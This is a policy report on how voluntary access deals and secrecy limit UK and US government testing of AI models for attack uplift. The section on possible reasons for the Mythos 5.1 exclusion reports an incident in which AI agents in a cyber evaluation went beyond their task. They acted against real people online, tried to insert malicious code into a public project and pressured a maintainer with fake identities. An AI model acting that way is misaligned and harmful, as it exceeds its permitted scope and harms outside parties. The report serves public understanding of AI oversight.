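# How Voluntary Access and Developer Review Limit Government Findings on AI Uplift

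## What are the US and UK testing institutes, and what is AI uplift?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. They test released models and, if the developer agrees, unreleased ones. Much of this work examines whether a model would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Specialists call this help "uplift". The public learns only part of what the institutes find, because the institutes depend on developers for early access and do not publish everything.

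### The two institutes

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its work was to test models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper justified state testing on the grounds that some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge, so only a government can run them. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

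The American institute, which has had three names, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding (written statements of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding) with Anthropic and OpenAI, and they covered major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US innovation policy, the Commerce Department adjusted the institute's priorities at the same time so that it would serve as industry's main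 point of contact in government.

The office's third name came from President Trump's September 2026 order to switch federal vocabulary from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Leong reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). By November the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. From here on, this report calls it CAISI regardless of the year.

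CAISI's mission is broader than testing for danger, and some of its other goals are in tension with that testing. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it both to unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, including the spread of AI through the US economy and competition with China. Uplift testing would fit under the security areas, but none of the five mentions it by name.

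CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The same story calls CAISI "tiny", while AISI describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Funding matters because the most informative tests of uplift are also among the slowest and most laborious.

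Neither institute is a regulator or can block a release. The UK government wrote in 2023 that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". CAISI works through voluntary agreements and voluntary standards, and its list of tasks does not include issuing licences or vetoing releases. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a safety pact that was also voluntary. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. An institute that finds something alarming can therefore warn the developer, brief the rest of the government or tell the public, but it cannot order the developer to do anything.

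### What uplift means

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task with an AI model, compared with the tools that person would otherwise use. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with existing tools)

Suppose researchers give a difficult task to two groups of novices. One group has a search engine, and 10% of its members finish. The other also has an AI model, and 25% finish. The uplift is 15 percentage points.

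In this toy result, the rise from 10% to 25% could also be described as the model making success two and a half times as likely, but so could a rise from 1% to 2.5%, a difference of only 1.5 points. The precision of the estimate depends on sample size. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 15-point difference runs from about 5 to about 25 points. With 20 in each group, the same percentages mean two successes against five, and chance could easily produce that gap.

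An uplift figure also applies only to the kind of person tested. A model might help a novice a lot and a trained virologist not at all, or the reverse if only the virologist can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly increase the number of people who could make and release a biological weapon. Some specialised biological models can do that and also extend what even experts could do. A study of novices can detect only the first effect.

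Uplift also depends on which existing tool a new model is compared with. AISI and its international partners usually compare it with internet search, but people who want to cause harm now have older AI models as well, including some that anyone can download. A new model may provide a large uplift over search but very little over last year's model.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures uplift on a harmless task as time saved, with another model as the baseline. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot gives no figure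 for what either model adds over working without AI.

### Four kinds of test

The AI Security Institute set out its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under its old name. Its four techniques differ in how close they come to the subtraction above.

Automated evaluations give a model large numbers of questions or longer tasks. A second language model grades the answers against a rubric from domain experts, and AISI calibrates that grader against human scores. These tests are quick and broad, but they do not resemble the way people use a model, and AISI warns against making strong claims from them alone.

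In agent evaluations, the model is given tools and works through a long task by itself. AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a target computer system. These challenges are easy to score because the agent either finds the flag or does not.

In expert red teaming, specialists probe what a model can and will do. They either follow the defined steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. This method goes deeper but covers a narrower area, and AISI usually tests each scenario only once.

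Of the four techniques, only human uplift studies measure uplift directly, because only they compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. The other three show how the model itself performed, for example that it answered 80% of the questions or found the flag. Inferring uplift from those results requires assuming that a novice would know what to ask, understand the reply and act on it correctly, and could not have found the same thing with a search engine. A model with excellent scores might therefore add little, and one with middling scores might add a lot if it is good at spotting beginners' mistakes.

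A model's test results come closest to measuring uplift when the model works as an agent. If a novice can hand the whole job to an agent, the novice's success rate will be close to the agent's own, and subtracting the success rate of novices with only a search engine gives a fair estimate of uplift. This method works better for cyber attacks than for biological ones, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work. The estimate also requires the test system to resemble a real, defended target.

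Uplift studies also have weaknesses. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a harmless task, and the results are only informative to the extent that this task resembles the dangerous one. AISI calls such studies time-consuming and not practical for every domain of concern. It uses them partly to gauge what level of model ability should cause worry, then checks for that level with cheaper automated tests. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND report by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and describes methodological problems at every stage of these studies, which borrow their design from the randomised controlled trials of medicine.

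So far, the institutes have more settled common methods for automated tests of a model, which are cheaper, than for measuring how much it helps a person. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which leaves human uplift studies out of scope and refers readers to RAND. CAISI took comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks until the end of March 2026. Its draft on uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out only on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

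### What a model can do and what a user can get

Developers use refusal training, filters, and monitoring to stop users from getting harmful help from their models. A test of the released product therefore measures the model's ability and these safeguards together. To separate them, testers need a "helpful-only" model, a version without the refusal training.

The earlier example can include a third group of novices, who use the released version of the model, which declines many of their questions. In this invented case, 10% succeed with a search engine, 25% with the helpful-only model, and 12% with the released version. The uplift is 15 percentage points for the helpful-only model and 2 for the released version. The 15-point figure is relevant to what would happen if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model. The 2-point figure describes what an ordinary user gets today, and it can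 change even if the underlying model doesn't, because developers tighten filters and users find ways around them.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommended almost this design to NIST, in which groups of participants use versions of a model with different levels of safeguards. AISI asks developers for both the helpful-only version and the version they intend to release, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off. Without this access, testers can mistake a model's refusal for inability. A tester who has only the guarded version must first break the safeguards, and a poor result may reflect the tester's lack of skill at breaking them more than any limit of the model.

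If an institute reports that it got past a model's safeguards, it has shown that users could obtain answers the developer meant to withhold, but not whether those answers would help anyone.

### From test to public finding

A result passes through five steps before the public can read it, and it can disappear or shrink at each of them.

1. Access. The developer lets the institute use the model. It may decline, or it may supply only the guarded version or an early one that differs from the final release.

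2. Testing. The institute runs the tests that the time and access allow. Under AISI's pilot approach, staff began with automated tests and moved on to red teaming and uplift studies only if the earlier results looked worrying, so a false negative at the start could end the inquiry. Coverage matters as well: AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, and a low score in one does not clear the others.

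3. Report to the developer. AISI aims to report back before release, and the US institute planned from the start to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. If the developer then fixes a weakness, a later publication may describe only the repaired model.

4. Decision to publish. A developer may have the chance to review a draft and ask for changes. The government may also decide that a finding is too sensitive to release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's findings as feeding into work with companies, national security partners and other countries, none of which requires publication.

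5. Publication. The institute publishes its own report, or the developer includes a summary in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Detail can still drop out here. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew two years of testing together into general trends, which is a different thing from a verdict on a named model.

Readers outside government often cannot tell why a result is missing, because nothing is published whether a developer refused access or the government classified an alarming finding. The absence of a report also does not mean that nobody ran a test. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader, its officials were under instructions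 to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research.

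## What do the agreements with developers require, and what remains secret?

AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because developers agree to provide them, so the wording of those agreements should determine much of what the institutes can find and disclose. Very little of that wording is public. Britain has published three memoranda with developers, but they mostly concern economic cooperation and barely mention testing. The United States has described its testing agreements in press announcements but has not published them. An American framework for reviewing models before release has also existed since August 2026, but the White House refuses to disclose its text.

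### The three British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, reached its memorandum with Anthropic first. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is dated 13 February 2025 and mostly concerns public services, science and support for start-ups. Only one sentence deals with AISI, and it says that through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The only access the memorandum mentions is citizens' access to government information and services.

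The OpenAI text is looser still. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), work on security risks "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, with "a new technical information sharing programme". Such a programme might give AISI early use of a model or consist of briefings about one.

Only the December agreement with Google DeepMind has a clause on access to models for security work. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It's unclear what "priority" means. AISI might get access before the public or before other outside testers, or it might only get faster service on models already on sale. The memorandum names four scientific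 tools that British researchers will get early, including AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext, but it doesn't name any model that AISI will test.

All three memoranda are "voluntary" and "not legally binding". The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which the Google DeepMind version extends to "any existing or future binding agreements". This wording preserves any existing contracts but does not confirm that there are any. AISI may well have binding terms with the developers on confidentiality or the handling of unreleased models, but the wording could equally cover an ordinary software contract. The references to existing partnerships are better evidence that AISI has some separate understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda do not reproduce its terms, and no text of it appears to be public.

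The published memoranda leave out nearly everything a reader would need to interpret AISI's results. They do not specify how long before release AISI should receive a model, whether the model should come with its safeguards on or off, or who decides on publication. AISI asks developers for helpful-only versions, but nothing in the published texts entitles it to one. If AISI publishes nothing about a new OpenAI model, OpenAI has not broken any published promise, and readers cannot tell from the memorandum whether AISI ever had the model.

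### CAISI's agreements

The public has NIST's summaries of the American agreements. NIST said the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". That is clearer about timing than any of the British texts, although NIST did not define "major" or give a number of days.

The arrangements continued after the change of administration. In September, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had worked with both companies, in partnership with AISI, to find security problems in their systems. It referred readers to blog posts on the companies' websites for details of the resulting improvements.

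On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the renegotiated deals were those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so its 2024 description of the agreements may no longer be accurate for either company.

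The May announcement is the best official account of what CAISI receives. According to NIST, developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", but NIST did not identify the developers or models that are exceptions. Readers therefore can't assume that a low CAISI score comes from testing a model without its safeguards, unless the report on that model specifies this.

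The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. NIST said the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding "in government" of AI capabilities and of international competition. The announcement doesn't list informing the public as a purpose. It doesn't forbid publication, but every purpose NIST listed could be met even if no findings are published.

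The Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web, relaying a Reuters report in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, wrote that the link first returned an error message and later redirected to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded when Reuters asked why. The Next Web interpreted the deletion as a sign of disagreement within the government, but acknowledged that the testing had not necessarily stopped. There is little evidence for any particular motive. The deleted page contained the announcement, not the agreements, so removing it did not change their terms, but outsiders have almost no information beyond announcements of this kind.

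### The voluntary review framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate route to government review. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

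The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe this as a 30-day review before public release. O'Brien, for the Associated Press, wrote of vetting "for up to a month before their public release". If a developer gave a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the order would let government testers start on 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, testers could not start until 2 October, when the trusted partners would already be using the model.

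The order's version is better for testers in this example, but "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before its partners get it and still comply with the wording. The order also doesn't specify whether government access continues between the release to partners and the public release.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, based on a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave a novice a great deal of help with a virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the White House meetings, defined the models as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition may be broader than the order's, because "national security risks" could include biology, but it is also narrower, because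 it excludes open models, which anyone can download and which a developer cannot recall after a bad result. For biological and chemical uplift, CAISI's own agreements are still the clearest American route to testing before release. The order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the framework.

The order's conditions on government access matter even more for publication. The order subjects access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. As worded, these restrict what the government may do with a developer's model. The use requirements might limit which tests officials run. The nondisclosure requirements might cover only the model and the company's trade secrets, or they might extend to the test results, which could give a developer a contractual ground for objecting to a public finding.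 The scope of these requirements depends on the text of the framework.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies whose models the government would review, had given feedback on a draft. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that they had submitted edits in late July. On 4 August officials went through the document with a larger group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. When Axios asked earlier about secrecy, the official replied that the material being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

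Secrecy may reduce the number of models the government sees. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. There is a reasonable case for keeping some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which are not currently public. Neither proposal would reveal test questions, and officials could also release the terms on confidentiality and publication without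 helping developers cheat.

The secrecy also affects AISI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to its questions. If AISI does not qualify and the framework has no exception for it, an American developer that joins might have to withhold a model from AISI until general release. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access would offer little protection because it is not legally binding.

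Critics also dispute whether the framework is voluntary. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that events have made this assurance empty. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, and lifted the controls only on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor.

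Both episodes came before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence of how it operates. But they give developers reason to think that declining a government request could hurt them. That may give government testers access to more models, but it does nothing to get the results published.

The voluntary safety pact of September 2026 is a separate arrangement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan, signed by six developers and centred on independent audits and internal controls.

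### The attempt to obtain the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, sent Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the complete text, records identifying the participating companies, and the legal authority behind the framework. It asked for the same kinds of record about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that resulted from the same order.

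El-Mallawany (2026) gave the court a sworn account of the slow replies in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. The cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text to be pasted into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction.

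The organisation narrowed its request in mid-September, and the government answered on 30 October without releasing any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

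Although the contents of the seven pages are unknown, the index shows that the government has been operating some version of the process for clearing trusted partners. The messages it lists about these partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and were still doing so six weeks after. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, although the index does not link the two.

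The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework itself: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for presidential and internal deliberations. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the government classified the document later, or the official was speaking imprecisely. The claim of privilege also looks weaker if this is the text that officials went through with companies on 4 August. The government's case for withholding the messages looks stronger, since it says the lists of partners derive from customer lists that developers supplied in confidence.

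Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. A judge can read the records in private and order the government to release all or part of them, so the seven pages could still become public.

The table sets out the main terms of each arrangement. Who decides whether a test result may be published is unknown for every row.

| Arrangement | Known from official texts and announcements | Reported by others | Unknown |
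|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research collaboration with AISI; not legally binding | Nothing further | Terms of the separate partnership with AISI, including any early access |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme; not legally binding | Nothing further | Terms of the separate partnership with AISI, including any early access |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for 36 months; not legally binding | Nothing further | Which models, how early, and with which safeguards |
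| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release, under the 2024 version; later renegotiation | Both companies renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan (Tom's Hardware) | The current text and what changed |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Testing before and after release; classified testing possible; safeguards "frequently" reduced or removed | Removal of the Commerce announcement (The Next Web) | The text, the length of access, and which models arrive with safeguards on |
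| Voluntary framework under Order 14409, August 2026 | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners; cyber threshold; no licensing power | Closed models only (Axios); a seven-page text dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny) | Participating companies, nondisclosure terms, and whether AISI can be a trusted partner |

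## What happens when a developer refuses access, and would legal powers help?

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting AISI test it. The company broke no law, and its published memorandum with Britain gave AISI no right to access the model. AISI seems to have regained early access to Anthropic's models about two months later, after the White House reportedly dropped its objection to sharing them. The episode has intensified a long-standing British debate about whether testing should be compulsory.

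### The Mythos 5.1 exclusion

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 together. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and blocks some sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lets vetted researchers do that work. At launch, only selected US organisations could use Mythos.

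The Financial Times reported the exclusion about a week later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that Anthropic had given comparable US organisations access. British officials told the paper they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

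The British government was much milder in public. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and that it had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Anthropic gave no reason for the decision. In its launch announcement, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, but neither it nor the British government said whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1 later.

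AISI had no access before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the model's safeguards. It could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. In April, it had reported that an earlier preview of Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. Without early access, it could not tell ministers before launch whether Mythos 5.1 did better.

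More exclusions seemed likely by late September. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that AISI would not get to test the new models, citing a Politico report of 24 September. According to Politico, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

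On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI their models before release without defying the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

There is good evidence that access then resumed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, attributes its findings to "pre-deployment testing". *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic released that model on 9 November. AISI had therefore regained early access, as well as access without safeguards, which matters most for measuring capability.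 Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that AISI had also tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

### Why Anthropic may have withheld the model

American policy is the most likely explanation. The June executive order had already put the US government ahead of other trusted partners. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the report and added that a White House official insisted participation was voluntary. Anthropic's launch announcement also fits this explanation, because it tied wider access to coordination with the US government.

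American pressure does not easily explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI got to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been limited to selected US organisations after a government review, so Ticong asks what made Mythos 5.1 different. OpenAI also gave AISI GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld its model. These facts may still be compatible with American pressure. The White House asked the companies to wait for an American review, so AISI could receive a model before the public did whenever that review finished early enough. Officials may also have applied the policy more strictly after the summer.

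Another possible reason is an incident in AISI's own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which it ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times in total. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents went beyond their task in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

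Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor estimate of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Some of its prompts led agents to wrongly treat the task as impossible within its intended limits, and it had no system designed to monitor the runs as they happened.

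Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if AISI had had access to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it would not have run its riskiest cyber tests on it.

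But a pause in cyber testing doesn't explain why the developer withheld the model altogether. AISI could have tested the model's knowledge of biology or the strength of its safeguards, and it tested GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

No report offers evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for publicising the incident, though the timing might also suggest it. Anthropic said in August that it looked forward to working with AISI on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. In an October follow-up on why the model had behaved as it did, AISI (2026) noted that Anthropic had carried out its own analysis. There is also little sign that Anthropic was hiding a worse-behaved model. In its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

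On balance, the late September events favour the American explanation, because the White House request also covered OpenAI, whose models had played only a small part in the July incident. The return of access is less useful evidence. AISI finished the first phase of its security work about ten days before the Telegraph reported the reversal, so both obstacles disappeared at nearly the same time.

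Neither explanation depends on how much uplift Mythos 5.1 would give an attacker. If either is right, the lack of an AISI result on that model is not evidence that it is safe or dangerous.

### Was this the first refusal?

Developers have disappointed the institute before. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, backed a legally non-binding plan for governments to test the next generation of models before and after release.

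Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, citing Politico, reported in May 2024 that three of the four major developers had failed to give the institute the agreed early access to their latest models. That month the institute published its first test results. They covered five models that were already public, and the institute would not name the models or their developers.

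In the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, British parliamentarians complained mainly about late and thin reporting, so it is not a clear case of refused access. Google released the model in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until some weeks later. Sixty parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Google answered that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

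The 2024 reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model kept from the institute before launch. ITPro makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. Even that could be wrong if Anthropic was one of the three developers in the 2024 report, whom Computer Weekly does not name. Most plausibly, Mythos 5.1 was the first known case of a developer refusing access after early testing had become routine. Several developers had not yet started sharing their models in advance in 2024, but Anthropic had been doing so before it stopped in 2026.

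Early testing looked routine by the summer of 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in Parliament on 8 July. He said AISI already had pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A restricted version such as Mythos 5.1 might not count as a "core" model.

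### What voluntary access does to the sample

If developers choose which models AISI sees, the tested models may differ from the untested ones. Suppose developers finish ten frontier models in a year, and three of them would give novices a large uplift. The developers withhold two of those three and one of the other seven. AISI tests the remaining seven models and finds large uplift in one, a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 30%. This gap can arise even if every test is accurate and nobody falsifies anything.

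The bias could also go the other way, because a developer may be keenest to share the models that worry it most in order to get help with their safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI the Mythos preview in April even though it was unusually good at cyber attacks. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown, and a finding such as "the models AISI tested gave little help with biology" can't be assumed to hold for models AISI did not test.

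The gap also varies by type of model. Narayan named only three developers, and a company outside that group may give AISI nothing in advance. Once a model is openly released, AISI can download and test it without permission. It cannot do this with a closed model that its developer uses only internally or, like Mythos 5.1, offers only to approved customers in another country.

Even when AISI publishes results, it may leave out the names of models and developers. In the December monitoring tests, AISI referred to one recent model only by the codename DERWENT and did not disclose its developer, according to 凤凰网. Readers can learn something about the general state of AI from DERWENT's scores, but they cannot use them to judge a particular product.

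### How much leverage does an institute have?

AISI's main leverage with developers is that its work helps them. Anthropic said in 2025 that findings from government testers had led it to change its defences, and a company that refuses access loses that help. It may also face bad publicity. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent".

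These consequences are small compared with those of angering Washington, which had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. The British government had little influence over that decision. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute concluded from the September exclusion that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He wrote that before access resumed, but the way it resumed rather supports his point. Access returned after American policy changed, and no report credits a British power with changing it.

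An institute that depends on developers' goodwill might also be more cautious about what it publishes. AISI's August report is evidence against this, because it named both companies' models and described their behaviour in unflattering detail. But AISI lost access to Anthropic's next Mythos model a few weeks later, and even if the two events were unconnected, officials elsewhere could conclude that publishing unflattering findings puts access at risk.

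### The argument for compulsory testing in Britain

Britain has discussed legislation without passing any. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, Narayan said only that a law could eventually form part of the government's approach.

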